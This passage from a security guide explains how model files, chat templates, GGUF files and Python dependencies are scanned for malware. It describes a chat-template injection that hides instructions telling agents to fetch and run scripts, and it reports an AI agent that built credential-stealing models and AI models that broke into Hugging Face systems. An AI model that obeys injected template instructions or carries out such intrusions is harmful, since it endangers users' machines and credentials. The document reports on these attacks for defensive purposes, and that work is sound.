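The tool stops when the file reaches the desired size, and it can produce thousands of files per second. Cisco first tried it on its own commercial scanner. Some valid but strange pickles crashed the scanner or made it exit before finishing its security checks. The developers added the missing validation and made the scanner continue after unexpected input. It then detected both sample attacks it had previously missed.

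Cisco next ran the fuzzer on ModelScan, Fickling and PickleScan and found that they shared similar flaws. In layered scanning, a file that crashes one scanner may therefore crash another, even if different people wrote the two scanners. When Cisco uploaded two of its samples to Hugging Face, some of the site's scanners stayed "Queued" indefinitely. ClamAV, despite its poor record on malicious pickles, flagged both as suspicious.

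According to Cisco, two of the three development teams responded quickly. Fickling 0.1.5 and PickleScan 0.0.32 contain fixes, but Cisco lists no fixed version of ModelScan. Fuzzing works well for this kind of flaw because a crash is easy to detect automatically. It is less useful for finding a dangerous function that a scanner accepts, because the tester needs another way to know that the verdict is wrong.

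### The dangerous operation is on no list

A scanner may read a whole file and still miss dangerous code in it. According to a security advisory from GitLab, a software development platform, PickleScan's denylist omitted certain modules until version 1.0.4. A malicious file could import those modules and PickleScan would report zero issues.

Some gaps come from what developers consider dangerous. GitLab's *GHSA-m7j5-r2p5-c39r* (2026) describes an operation that creates empty files anywhere on a server and was not covered by denylists designed to stop code execution. It cannot overwrite or change existing files, so it is much less serious than a reverse shell, but a user would not expect loading a model to create these files.

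According to OSV's *PYSEC 2025 153*, PickleScan also used to look for exact matches between module names and its denylist, so it failed to recognise parts of a listed package. JFrog, which reported the flaw, found that PickleScan graded such an import as suspicious instead of dangerous. An organisation that blocked suspicious imports would still have stopped the file.

The catalogue page *mmaitre314 picklescan Vulnerabilities* lists 58 published flaws in PickleScan since 2025. None appears in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. The worrying total partly reflects how much attention researchers have paid to an open-source tool that Hugging Face uses. A scanner with no published flaws may have had less scrutiny.

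Users benefit from the fixes only if they install them. piwheels' *picklescan*, a page on a site that distributes Python packages, lists 20 releases between 26 February 2025 and 2 March 2026. An organisation that installed the tool once and never updated it would soon have been using a version with publicly documented flaws. Even users who update promptly have to wait for a fix to be released. The three flaws that JFrog reported on 29 June 2025 were not fixed until 2 September.

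Developers disagree about whether to keep extending denylists or to switch to allowlists. Trail of Bits favours allowlists. To show the weakness of denylists, it uploaded a test file to Hugging Face that could replace the expected model with another one from the internet, and none of the site's scanners flagged it. JFrog prefers a denylist that a dedicated research team keeps up to date, and it sells such a product. It argues that an overly restrictive allowlist delays projects and encourages developers to bypass or disable the check.

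JFrog's concern is reasonable. PickleBall, which builds a separate allowlist for each machine-learning library, blocked all 84 files labelled malicious in its dataset but also rejected 51 of the 252 harmless ones. Many of the rejections involved YOLO, a popular family of object-detection models. Qin and colleagues report that PickleBall could not load 36 of the 51 YOLO models. Still, an allowlist blocks a new technique from the start, while a denylist protects against it only after someone has discovered it. An allowlist is the safer default if an organisation has someone who can review exceptions.

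### The import alone does not show what the file will do

Even a perfect list of function names would leave some cases undecided, because a function's effect depends on how the file uses it. For example, `functools.partial` takes another function and fixes some of its arguments in advance. A weather model from the European forecasting centre ECMWF uses it to prepare functions that build the model's layers, but an attacker could use it to prepare a function that starts a program. The three scanners that Qin and colleagues compared with DITTO all wrongly flagged the weather model because of this import.

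The function `getattr` causes the same difficulty. One harmless model uses it to fetch fixed settings, such as the learning-rate schedule, but a malicious file can use it to reach a function the scanner would have recognised by name. To tell them apart, a scanner has to trace how each file uses `getattr` after importing it, as DITTO does.

Sometimes the meaning of an instruction also depends on what came before it. Qin and colleagues built two test attacks that first changed Python's registry of numbered imports. ModelScan finished analysing both files and found nothing wrong. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it didn't recognise the library that manages the registry. Fickling failed to read either file because of a bug. A scanner needs to track such changes to determine what the file does, but PickleScan's result shows that flagging unrecognised imports can catch an attack without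 tracking them.

Other information is outside the model file. A pickle can name a function whose code is in an installed package or in a script elsewhere in the download. Ali and Case found two malicious files that referred to scripts missing from the dataset, so nobody could tell from those files alone what the code would have done. Missing packages create the same problem and caused five of ModelShield's misses. When the code is missing, a static scanner can read only the names in the file, and the file fails to load in a dynamic scanner. An organisation should therefore scan the complete download. If it uses a dynamic scanner, it should install the package versions it plans to use in production.

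### How three common scanners compare

Before developing DITTO, Qin and colleagues tested ModelScan, PickleScan and Fickling on 715 pickle-based files:

- 685 files from popular Hugging Face repositories that had no valid scan result on the site
- 21 files that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe
- seven test attacks that used complicated packaging, based on earlier research
- the two registry attacks

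The team inspected the 706 files from Hugging Face by hand and found nothing malicious. The false-positive rates below cover only the files that each scanner finished scanning.

| Scanner | Scans completed | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 69.8% | 4.2% |
| PickleScan | 97.5% | 25.4% |
| Fickling | 98.3% | 99.6% |

No scanner in the table did well on both measures. ModelScan raised few false alarms but left almost a third of the files unfinished. Fickling finished scanning nearly all the files but flagged almost every one. That result is for its short default allowlist, not its longer one for machine learning.

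These rates may not apply to ordinary downloads. Most of the sampled files had no valid result from Hugging Face, which may have made the sample unusually hard to scan. The false-positive rates also depend on the mix of files. Among the harmless files that ModelScan finished scanning, the only ones it flagged were from the 21 that Hugging Face had labelled unsafe, mostly YOLO models that use `getattr`.

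The published false-negative rate for ModelScan on this sample, 0.4 per cent, is misleading. ModelScan finished scanning only two of the nine attacks, the registry files, and missed both, so its false-negative rate on the malicious files it analysed was 100 per cent. The published figure appears to come from dividing the two misses by all 499 files that ModelScan finished scanning, including harmless ones.

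Qin and colleagues then added the 336 PickleBall files to create the PickleBench benchmark. After they corrected one label, it contained 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. DITTO's results are averages over three runs because its language model does not always give the same answer.

| Scanner | Scans completed | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.776 |
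| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.382 |
| Fickling | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 0.966 |

The same team built both DITTO and the benchmark, which gives DITTO an advantage. The researchers had used about two-thirds of the files to study the other scanners' weaknesses before designing their own. They also made nine of the attacks. The other 83 malicious files come from PickleBall, so DITTO's success does not depend only on attacks that its developers had prepared. A test on files new to both the developers and their tool would provide stronger evidence.

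In another respect, the comparison favours DITTO's rivals, because the error rates and F1 scores leave out every file that a scanner failed to finish. ModelScan's published figures imply that it finished 83 of the 92 malicious files and caught 76. If the nine unfinished files count as misses, its detection rate falls from 92 to 83 per cent and its F1 score from 0.776 to about 0.74. PickleScan's false-negative rate of zero likewise omits the seven attacks with complicated packaging, none of which it managed to scan.

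DITTO's largest advantage over PickleScan is that it raises fewer false alarms. PickleScan wrongly flagged about 270 harmless files, while DITTO flagged an average of seven. Much of that improvement depends on showing the language model only the relevant parts of the file. When Qin and colleagues gave the model the complete record of the loading process, false alarms rose to 50 and the F1 score fell to 0.785. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite as its language model, DITTO classified every file in the benchmark correctly.

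### "No issue found" and "not analysed"

A scan that produces no warnings is some evidence that a file is safe, but only if the scanner could read the file. Anyone who checks only for warnings can't tell a clean result from an unread file, and this can affect many files. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) reports an eBay benchmark in which ModelScan's verdicts were all correct but covered only 67 of 135 groups of test files.

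Unfinished files may also be riskier than the rest, because an attacker can deliberately make a scan fail. In the 1,000-file example from the beginning, 8 per cent of the unfinished files were malicious, compared with 0.2 per cent of the files the scanner analysed and passed.

According to its PyPI page, ModelScan returns exit code 0 after a completed scan with no findings, 2 after a failed scan and 3 if it received no supported files. Other software can lose this distinction. For example, the source code of *securegit 0.8.5* on Docs.rs, a program that can run ModelScan, turns code 3 into an empty list of findings, and a comment there describes the outcome as "not an error". ModelScan did work as intended, but a user who sees an empty list could easily conclude that the model is clean.

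PickleScan's exit codes give less detail. Its documentation, PyPI's *Security scanner detecting Python Pickle files performing suspicious actions*, lists one code for finding no malware, one for finding malware and one for a failed scan, but none for a run in which the tool found nothing to examine. The printed summary does give the number of scanned files, so an automated check should compare it with the number PickleScan should have read.

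Some commercial products report these cases separately. In Palo Alto Networks' *Viewing Scan Results*, a scan ends as "ALLOWED", "BLOCKED" or "ERROR", and "ERROR" means that the scanner reached no verdict. A separate field counts skipped files, and an organisation should check it even when the overall result is "ALLOWED". OPSWAT's *Description of Scan Result Codes* covers a file-scanning service that has different codes for an unsupported file type and for an archive that takes more than 30 minutes to process.

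JFrog advises organisations to remove a model immediately if its automated scan fails for any reason. This will sometimes block a harmless model that uses an unusual format. The user can then look for a safetensors version or use another scanner that supports the format. The organisation can keep the original out of its internal registry until one of these options works.

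## What else in a model download can cause harm?

A scanner can correctly report that a weights file is harmless and still miss the dangerous part of the download. In two attacks that security companies reported in late 2026, the attackers published repositories (the online folders where a hub keeps a model's files) that contained no weights. They put their code in Python files, which a pickle scanner does not check.

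The table shows which tools can examine each part of a download other than the weights, and which tools are likely to miss a danger there. It leaves out required packages, which need separate scanners.

| Part | Tools that can examine it | Tools likely to miss a danger in it |
|---|---|---|
| Python files | Malware scanners and static analysers for source code; dynamic scanners that run the files | Pickle scanners |
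| Chat template | Template scanners; tools that compare it with the original developer's template | Pickle scanners; antivirus programs; dynamic scanners that record only system calls |
| Unread bytes in a GGUF file | Scanners that compare the file's length with its header | Pickle scanners; antivirus programs, if the malware is new or compressed; dynamic scanners |
| Archive | Scanners that unpack it and check each file inside | Scanners that do not support the format or do not recognise the file as an archive |
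| Model card | A human reviewer | Model scanners of every kind |

### Python files and trust_remote_code

Publishers who supply helper code in Python list the files under `auto_map` in the model's configuration file. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for loading models, should run these files only if the user has set `trust_remote_code` to true. The files then run with the user's permissions before the library reads any weights.

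*An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) calls remote code execution a critical security concern and links it to the flexibility that makes model hubs useful. The option to run a repository's code applies to all of the code or none of it, so someone who needs an unusual model has to read the files or trust the publisher.

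Attackers took advantage of that trust in September and October 2026. Antipov (2026) reports in *Хотели запустить Qwen2, а запустили криптоферму. На Hugging Face обнаружили массовую подмену* that the security company Pluto Security found 31 malicious repositories from seven Hugging Face accounts. The attackers presented them as small test versions of Qwen2, a well-known language model, to attract people who run models on servers with graphics cards. They did not need to exploit a software flaw. Anyone who loaded one of the models with `trust_remote_code` on got a hidden program that mined cryptocurrency on their server, and some versions also opened a reverse shell.

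The most popular of these repositories had 28,412 downloads by 28 October and contained no model, only a script that installed the miner. Hugging Face's automated checks did not flag it. Antipov reports that the site's scanners from Protect AI and JFrog checked for known malware and dangerous file formats, but did not detect what the Python code would do. Pluto Security warns that the download count does not show how many servers were infected. The attacker's main wallet had received only about $5,000.

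Hugging Face and ModelScope, a Chinese model hub, deleted the accounts behind the campaign's first wave of repositories, but 19 more appeared within days. A list of banned accounts or model names would therefore have given only brief protection.

The attacker later added a script that could break out of a container and take over the host server. This threatens dynamic scanning because some tools, including ModelTracer, load suspect models in a container. An organisation that runs unknown code to observe it would be safer using a separate virtual machine that holds no credentials.

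### Credential theft by an AI agent

JFrog reported a smaller campaign on 24 November 2026 in *The Agent That Robbed Itself*, which ThreatRoundup's *An AI Agent Built Hugging Face Malware, Then Leaked Its Own Keys* (2026) summarises. A new Hugging Face account published a fake version of the language model Llama. The fake model had the same credential-stealing code in Python files and in two pickles, and its chat template also included an attempt to run code.

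Up-to-date software blocks two of these three routes. PyTorch 2.6 and later refuse to load the pickles by default, and Transformers runs chat templates in a sandbox that stops this one. The Python files would still run for anyone who turned on `trust_remote_code`.

The code first ran 14 seconds after the upload, on the machine that had built it. It collected that machine's credentials, including an API key and a database password, and published them in a Hugging Face repository. The credentials showed that the machine was running ARTEX, an AI agent for offensive security work, on OpenAI's GPT-5.4. An agent is a system in which a language model uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks. JFrog concluded with high confidence that the agent had built, uploaded and tested the model. It has not identified the person directing the agent.

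Five hours later the same account, under a new name, published a second model that had no weights. Hugging Face showed no warning for it, and a pickle scanner would have had nothing to examine. Hugging Face disabled all 13 of the account's repositories that day, and JFrog found no sign that the code had stolen anything from a real victim.

A source-code scanner is more likely to catch such files. Python code is ordinary text, and these files read passwords and keys and then uploaded them, which is unusual for code that describes a model's layers. A size check would have exposed the reverse-shell model of March 2026, and it would also have raised suspicion about the second model and the most popular fake Qwen2.

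Network monitoring is less reliable here because the stolen data went to Hugging Face, which any computer downloading models has a good reason to contact. ThreatRoundup recommends letting servers that load models download from Hugging Face but not upload to it.

### When the safeguard fails

A user who leaves `trust_remote_code` off should be safe from Python files in a repository. In June and July 2026, security companies disclosed flaws in two Hugging Face libraries that broke this protection.

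Pluto Security disclosed CVE-2026-4372, a flaw in Hugging Face Transformers, on 4 June. An attacker could put a payload in a model's configuration file, and Transformers would run it during an ordinary load even with `trust_remote_code` set to false (SiliconANGLE, *Critical Hugging Face Transformers flaw ran attacker code on a routine model*, 2026). The flaw affected versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x (Tarre, *Hugging Face Transformers flaw enabled remote code*, 2026). An organisation that followed Hugging Face's security advice could still have exposed its cloud credentials.

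The second disclosure concerned Diffusers, a library with about seven million downloads a month. *Bugs in Hugging Face Diffusers Bypass Custom Code Safeguard* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Zafran found several ways around the option, all with the same cause. The library checked for custom code at one point and loaded the code at another, so it could load unchecked code. PickleScan had a similar weakness when it and PyTorch read different parts of the same file.

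In one case, Diffusers requested the configuration twice but applied the check only to the first response. A publisher could get new code past the check by changing the file between the two requests, which were about 0.3 seconds apart in Zafran's tests. This worked only when the user had no saved copy of the model. However, loading from a saved copy was not a reliable defence, because another flaw caused Diffusers to skip the check for local copies.

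Hugging Face fixed these flaws in Diffusers 0.38.0, released on 1 May, by moving the check to the step that loads the code. Zafran published its findings on 27 July. It also reported a similar flaw in Transformers, which it says Hugging Face's security team has acknowledged.

No scan of a weights file could have found these problems. An organisation can find the vulnerable library by checking its installed packages. It can also search each repository for Python files and for configuration entries that refer to code, regardless of the `trust_remote_code` setting. The search for Python files is independent of the library's own check, so it could have found custom code that Diffusers overlooked. That search might have missed the Transformers flaw, because the payload was in the configuration file.

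Datasets can contain the same kinds of code. In July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which later published a timeline, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026). According to techscoop's *Hugging Face AI-Agent Breach*, the attack started with a malicious dataset that used custom loading code and a template in its configuration to run commands on one of the company's machines. An organisation that checks only models for custom code would miss such a dataset.

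### Chat templates

Publishers write chat templates in Jinja, a language for combining fixed text with data. The software running a model applies the template before each reply. Models in safetensors or PyTorch formats usually come with the template in a separate file, so changing the weights format does not remove the risk.

A malicious template may be written to escape from Jinja and run commands on the computer. Hugging Face studied a vulnerability of this kind in *gguf chat template exploit analysis* (2024). Sandboxes now stop many such attempts. *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims* (Düzgün, 2026) reports that runtimes (the software that runs models) written in C++ use a restricted template engine with no Python behind it. A server that uses plain Jinja remains exposed.

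A template can also add instructions to the conversation without showing them to the user. A sandbox cannot prevent this, because templates are meant to add text. For example, the ordinary template in ggml-org's *Qwen3.5-0.8B-GGUF* inserts a list of available tools and detailed rules for calling them. Flagging every template that adds instructions would raise many false alarms, so a scanner has to assess what the model is being instructed to do.

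On 26 November 2026, Düzgün's open-source security project, Malspark, scanned all 3,273,389 public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious GGUF models from two accounts. The models had been downloaded 2,428 times by the next day. Three were identical copies published by the account timdedid. If a user's message contained the words "What is", their chat template added a fake system instruction to download and run a script.

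The instruction was meant for agents that can run commands. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Trojaner in GGUF-Modellen auf Hugging Face* that the attack would work only if the model followed the instruction and the agent had permission to run the command. Malspark could not recover the script, so nobody has reported what it would have done.

Researchers had already shown that this was possible. Düzgün cites a July 2025 demonstration by Pillar Security and a 2026 study in which Fogel and colleagues tested the attack on 18 models and four runtimes. Hodgkinson observes in *Trust at Inference Time* that an attacker does not have to retrain the model, and the weights can be completely clean.

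Pickle scanners do not read templates. A dynamic scanner that records system calls would probably pass these models too, because the template only changes the text given to the model, and the harmful step happens later, in an agent outside the scanner. Malspark's scanner, gguf-radar, examines the template without running it.

A reviewer can also compare the template with the one from the model's original developer. A tool listed on PyPI runs both templates on ten fixed conversations, including one with a tool call, and reports any difference in the output. If the original is no longer available, the tool gives a warning. Ten conversations cannot cover every trigger, so the reviewer should also compare the text of the two templates.

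An organisation can also replace the supplied chat template with one it has reviewed. For GGUF files, the llama.cpp runtime's `--chat-template-file` option does this. It works even if every scanner has missed a problem in the supplied template, but someone must maintain a reviewed template for each family of models.

### Bytes that no loader reads

A GGUF file begins with a header and a table giving the position of each array of weights, followed by the arrays themselves. A runtime such as llama.cpp reads only the arrays listed in the table and ignores anything after the last one, so an attacker can append a program to the file without changing how the model behaves. The safetensors format prevents this because its loader rejects any file with data outside the header and the listed arrays.

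The other two models that Malspark found, from an account named Mir2k, had a Windows trojan in this unread area. The trojan could steal saved passwords, record keystrokes, take webcam pictures and mine cryptocurrency. Loading the model did not start it, but the chat template instructed the model to begin every reply with a command that, if a user ran it, would extract the trojan from the model file and start it.

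Mir2k uploaded the two models on 22 and 24 November with clean templates and added the malicious instruction on 26 November. A scanner that checked only templates would have passed both models on 25 November, even though the trojan was already in the files. A scanner that looked for bytes after the last array could have flagged them as soon as they were uploaded.

The change also affects organisations that scan a model once and download it again later, because the earlier scan result does not apply to the new file. Anyone who downloaded a model before 26 November has the trojan but not the instruction that leads users to run it.

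In principle, a scanner can easily find the extra bytes by calculating from the header where the last array ends and comparing that position with the length of the file. Antivirus programs, however, have to recognise the malware itself. ThreatRoundup's *Poisoned AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a RAT Inside the Model* (2026) says that neither they nor pickle scanners raised an alert on the live files. One of the two files held the trojan in compressed form, without the patterns that antivirus programs search for.

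Large files can also escape virus scanning. Cornelißen writes that Hugging Face, according to its documentation, scans only files under 2 gigabytes for viruses. One of the Mir2k files was a model with nine billion parameters, which is normally larger than that.

The gguf-radar scanner checks for extra bytes and can build a clean copy of the file with the same weights. Cornelißen had not tested it and noted that its code had been public only since 27 November. A scanner is also third-party software that someone has to check, and he advises users to read the code first and run the tool in isolation.

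A length check covers only the end of the file. According to Local Model Watch's *Hugging FaceのGGUFモデルにマルウェア、テンプレート改ざんの手口* (2026), Malspark showed in the lab that attackers could also hide data in enlarged gaps between sections of a GGUF file or in blocks of weights that the model multiplies by zero.

### What the Malspark scan could detect

The scan found five malicious models among 3.27 million repositories, but only 226,310 of those repositories, about 7 per cent, had the GGUF files it was designed to check. According to Local Model Watch, Malspark analysed 572,184 chat templates without running them, and read only the header and end of each GGUF file to avoid downloading 2.56 petabytes of weights. Researchers then reviewed the suspicious results by hand and excluded security tests and research samples.

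The method can find suspicious templates and programs attached to the end of a GGUF file, but not a malicious pickle, a harmful Python file, a misleading model card or malware hidden among the weights in the middle of a file. It could also miss a template whose instructions did not look suspicious enough for a researcher to review.

The scan covered only Hugging Face, on a single day. The site had disabled the repositories in the JFrog case two days earlier, so they could not appear in the results. The scan also did not cover Ollama, another site for downloading local models, where Cornelißen found an exact copy of the timdedid file with 173 downloads on 29 November. The five models are therefore a minimum count for one file format on Hugging Face, not an estimate of all the malware on the site.

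The download count rose from 1,502 on 26 November to 2,428 the next day, and *Five Malicious AI Models on Hugging Face Hid a Windows Trojan* (Faisal, 2026) gives 2,807 for 28 November. Hugging Face had disabled all five repositories by 29 November. The site counts downloads, not people, as Düzgün acknowledges in his text, although his title refers to more than 2,400 "victims". Nobody knows how many users ran the command that started the trojan.

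### Archives

An archive can contain any of these files, or another archive. A scanner has to unpack each layer and apply the right check to each file. If it cannot unpack an archive, the contents remain unscanned, as happens with RAR files in ModelAudit.

A model file can also be a ZIP archive without appearing to be one. Programs read a GGUF model file from the beginning but look for a ZIP archive's list of contents at the end. Malspark joined the two formats in a lab test, and the resulting file loaded normally as a model but also worked as an archive from which Python could import code. Loading the model does not run that code; another program has to open the file as an archive.

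A scanner that identifies files only by their extension or first few bytes would treat a GGUF model with an archive appended to it as an ordinary GGUF file, and might never look for the archive. The length check for GGUF files should reveal the archive, because it comes after the model. A scanner can also search every file, whatever its name, for signs of a second format.

### Model cards and impersonation

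The model card is the page where a publisher describes a model and explains how to use it. Readers expect it to contain commands, so it is a convenient place for an attacker to put a harmful one. NHIMG describes an attack in which users downloaded a repository with a name similar to a genuine one's and followed its instructions to run a loader program on Windows. The loader fetched another command from the internet, and the final malware stole passwords, login tokens and cryptocurrency wallet files. Because users started the program directly, neither safetensors nor `trust_remote_code` could have stopped it.

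An antivirus program can check a loader included in the repository, but it cannot check malware that the loader has yet to download. A dynamic model scanner loads the model but does not follow the instructions on the model card. Running the program the card suggests in a sandbox would give better evidence. HiddenLayer did this with malware from a popular Hugging Face repository and recorded it sending stolen data to an outside server.

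Attackers also use Hugging Face pages to reach people who have no interest in models. *Hackers Flood Hugging Face and GitHub With 5,000+ Fake Game Cheat Malware* (The Hacker News, December 2026) reported that 3,501 Hugging Face Spaces, which normally host small web applications, were promoting fake video game cheats. One installer contained information-stealing malware. A scan of model files would not have found these pages.

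Most of these attacks relied on a plausible name or description, so it is worth checking who published a model before scanning it. Cornelißen recommends starting from the link on the original developer's website and examining the account as well as the model's name. This is harder for modified models, which often come from someone other than the original developer. All five models that Malspark found were advertised as "uncensored" or similar variants. A high download count is poor evidence that such a publisher is trustworthy, since the most popular fake Qwen2 had more than 28,000 downloads.

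## How are the software packages around a model scanned?

A model cannot run without other software. Even a safetensors file needs a library such as Transformers to load it, and that library depends on other packages, mostly from PyPI. An organisation needs to check whether each package contains a known flaw and whether someone has built or altered it to do harm.

Finding known flaws and finding malicious code require different tools. Transformers 5.1.0 is a legitimate package with the serious flaw disclosed in June 2026. It appears in lists of known flaws, but a tool that looks for malicious code would probably pass it today because its code looks like that of any other library. The LiteLLM releases that stole passwords in March 2026 were malicious, but a tool that looks up known flaws would have passed them on the morning of the attack because no list mentioned them.

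### Looking up known flaws

Software composition analysis answers the first question in three steps:

1. List every package the project uses, with its exact version. This includes indirect dependencies, the packages that other packages require.
2. Look up each name and version in a database of advisories, which are reports of known flaws. An advisory usually gives a range of affected versions.
3. Report the matches and, where one exists, the version that fixes the flaw.

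Suppose a model's instructions require Transformers, and the installer selects version 5.1.0. The advisory covers versions 4.56.0 through 5.2.x, so the tool reports a match without reading any of the library's code.

pip-audit, which Trail of Bits helps to maintain with support from Google, works on Python projects. It examines either the packages already installed on a machine or a requirements file, the usual list of packages a project asks for. It then checks them against the Python community's own advisory database or OSV, a larger database that covers many programming languages. It can also upgrade vulnerable packages automatically.

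Google's OSV-Scanner handles many languages and usually starts from a lock file, which records the exact version of every direct and indirect dependency. For some kinds of project, it can work out the indirect dependencies itself. Google's *Supported Languages and Lockfiles* describes how, for Java projects, the tool fetches each package's requirements from an online service and uses them to build a dependency graph. According to OSV-Scanner's documentation, the tool sends package names, versions and ecosystems to outside services but no source code, so a company can use it on confidential projects.

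pip-audit can save the list from the first step as an SBOM in CycloneDX, a common format for such lists. When a new advisory appears, the organisation can check its saved SBOMs to find every affected system.

Indirect dependencies matter because a project's developers may not know about them. *PyPitfall* (2025) analysed the requirements of 378,573 PyPI packages and found that 4,655, about 1 per cent, always bring in a dependency version with a known flaw. Another 141,044, or 37 per cent, allow such a version, which the installer may or may not select.

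Model repositories don't always come with a complete list of requirements. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerable Package Dependencies in LLM Repositories* (2025) therefore searched the code in open language-model projects for import statements. It identified 388 external packages and collected 890 known vulnerabilities in the projects' dependencies. But import statements don't give version numbers, so this method shows only which packages to investigate.

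### Why the tools disagree

Tools that follow the same three steps can produce very different results. *Software Dark Matter* (2026) cites a test in which Imtiaz and colleagues ran nine tools on one Java and JavaScript application. The tools reported between 17 and 332 vulnerable dependencies, and the researchers advised against relying on any single tool.

Some of the disagreement comes from the list of packages. Trivy, a popular open-source scanner, finds indirect dependencies in the lock files of the Python tools Poetry and uv, but not in an ordinary requirements file. A team that gives it only a requirements file could get a misleadingly short report because most of the packages are missing. *A Reality Check on SBOM-based Vulnerability Management* (2025) found that Trivy and another tool, Syft, can produce identical and complete lists given a suitable lock file. *Mind the Gap* (2026),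 which used lock files as the reference for judging SBOM tools, still found differences and attributes them to ambiguities in the SBOM specifications.

Manually installed software is harder to list. *Software Dark Matter* also cites a study of more than 3,500 container images, bundles of a program and everything it needs to run. About half the images contained manually installed packages, and prominent SBOM tools missed between 30 and 70 per cent of those installations.

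Tools given the same list of packages may still consult different databases or interpret them differently. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (2025), a literature review, describes a comparison in which Trivy and Grype analysed the same 1,151 SBOMs. Trivy reported 309,022 vulnerabilities and Grype 43,553. It is not possible to tell from these totals alone which tool was right.

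Mandl, Mandl and colleagues (2026), in *A Ground-Truth-Based Evaluation of Vulnerability Detection Across Multiple Ecosystems*, tried to answer that question. They gave five tools and services the same exact package versions, which removed any differences in listing dependencies. They then compared the findings with 1,000 entries from OSV, 250 of them for PyPI packages. The PyPI results were:

| Tool or service | Found | Missed | Findings not in the OSV reference |
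|---|---|---|---|
| Snyk | 237 | 13 | 119 |
| Trivy | 234 | 16 | 90 |
| GitHub Advisory Database | 215 | 35 | 320 |
| Sonatype OSS Index | 195 | 55 | 172 |
| OWASP Dependency-Track | 172 | 78 | 89 |

The findings in the last column aren't necessarily false alarms, because some may be real flaws that OSV lacked. Using OSV as the reference also favours tools that use its data, such as Trivy, and leaves OSV-Scanner untested.

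Mandl and colleagues give several reasons why tools' results differ. Older databases describe affected software by vendor and product, which may not match a PyPI package name. Tools can also give different results when checking whether a version falls within an advisory's range. A tool's results for one language may be a poor guide to its results for another. Dependency-Track, for example, found all 250 flaws in the Java packages but did worst on Python.

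The study also published counts of the flaws that one tool in each pair found and the other missed. These counts can be used to work out how many both missed. Across all four programming ecosystems, Snyk missed 98 of the 1,000 entries and Dependency-Track missed 93, but only two entries were missed by both. Trivy missed the fewest overall, 39, but Dependency-Track also missed 23 of those. Snyk therefore complemented Dependency-Track much better than Trivy did, even though Snyk missed more flaws by itself.

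### Libraries hidden inside packages

Some Python packages include compiled copies of libraries written in other languages, such as OpenSSL, which handles encryption. *Cross-Ecosystem Vulnerability Analysis for Python Applications* (Alexopoulos, Alexopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports such copies in only 1,878 of the 100,000 most popular PyPI packages, but 28 per cent of PyPI depends on those packages directly or indirectly.

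A scanner that checks only the names of Python packages misses these libraries. Even a scanner that finds them can report a flaw that has already been fixed, because version numbers can be misleading. Linux distributions often fix a flaw in an old version of a library without moving to a new one, so a copy taken from such a distribution includes the fix but keeps the old version number.

Alexopoulos and colleagues built a tool, PyXSieve, to find out where each copy of a library came from. Packaging software changes some of a library's metadata but not its program code, so PyXSieve computes a hash of that code and looks it up in a database of libraries from past Linux releases. If there is no match, PyXSieve treats the library as one that the package's developer compiled from the original source, and usually gets the library's version by calling one of its functions. This runs part of the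 library, so it is unsuitable for a package that may be malicious unless done in isolation.

On 217 bundled libraries, PyXSieve found 99.5 per cent of the applicable flaws and raised no false alarms. For each of four other tools, at most a third of the reported flaws applied. The comparison is not fully independent, because the researchers used PyXSieve's own hash matching to establish the correct answer for 188 of the libraries. Still, a hash match is strong evidence of a library's origin, and the other tools do have difficulty with repaired copies.

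### Deciding what to fix first

A longer list of flaws is useful only if someone can act on it. Reports of new flaws surged in 2026, so a team that tries to fix them all in the order they arrive may spend its time on flaws that cannot affect it.

Severity ratings help, but they describe a flaw in general, not its effect on a particular system. According to nocomplexity, a guide to security tools, OSV-Scanner also bases its upgrade advice on how deep the package is in the dependency graph, whether a fix exists and how much an upgrade would achieve for the effort.

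A more precise method is reachability analysis, which traces whether a program can ever call the flawed function. Alexopoulos and colleagues applied it to one flaw in each of ten commonly bundled libraries. Of the 241 popular packages that included OpenSSL, 179 appeared vulnerable to its flaw by version number. Checking the origin of each copy reduced this to 102, and the package's Python code could reach the flawed function in only six. For a flaw in curl, a library for transferring data, the same steps reduced the count from 37 packages to eight and then to none.

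Those six packages should be fixed first. The other 96 can reasonably be fixed later, but they should not be recorded as safe, because they still contain the flaw and this kind of analysis can miss a route to it that the program constructs while running.

A team that decides a flaw doesn't affect its product can say so in a VEX statement, a machine-readable note that scanners can use to suppress the warning. *Hidden Dependencies and Component Variants in SBOM-Based Software Composition Analysis* (2026) tested how several tools handle these notes in Java projects and found inconsistent results. An organisation that relies on VEX should therefore check that its scanner suppresses only the intended warnings.

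### Recognising a malicious package

A new piece of malware has no advisory, so a scanner has to examine the package itself. GuardDog, an open-source tool from the monitoring company Datadog, reads a package's code and metadata without running the code. Datadog's *Introducing GuardDog 3.0* (2026) describes two types of rules. One identifies what a package can do, such as send data over the network. The other detects signs of a threat, such as the names of files that hold passwords. Many legitimate packages use the network, so GuardDog combines the two types to find places where a package can do something harmful and appears to be doing it.

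GuardDog then gives the package a risk score out of ten. The severity of the worst risk and the code's similarity to typical malware each count for 30 per cent of the score. The attack's completeness and sophistication each count for 20 per cent. A complete attack might run code during installation, collect passwords and send them to the attacker. A score below five suggests the package is harmless, and a score above seven suggests it is malicious.

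A Python package can run code during installation, before anyone uses it. This applies mainly to source distributions, which contain a setup script. Most installations instead use wheels, a ready-built format that the installer only unpacks. A malicious wheel can still add a file that Python runs the next time it starts, and rules that examine only setup scripts would miss it.

Some scanners also check a package's reputation. GuardDog looks for names that resemble those of popular packages and for suspiciously high version numbers. Packj, another tool, flags long gaps between releases and maintainers whose email domain has expired, since a stranger could register the domain and take over the account. These checks work best against new impostors and offer little protection when an attacker takes control of a well-known package with a good reputation.

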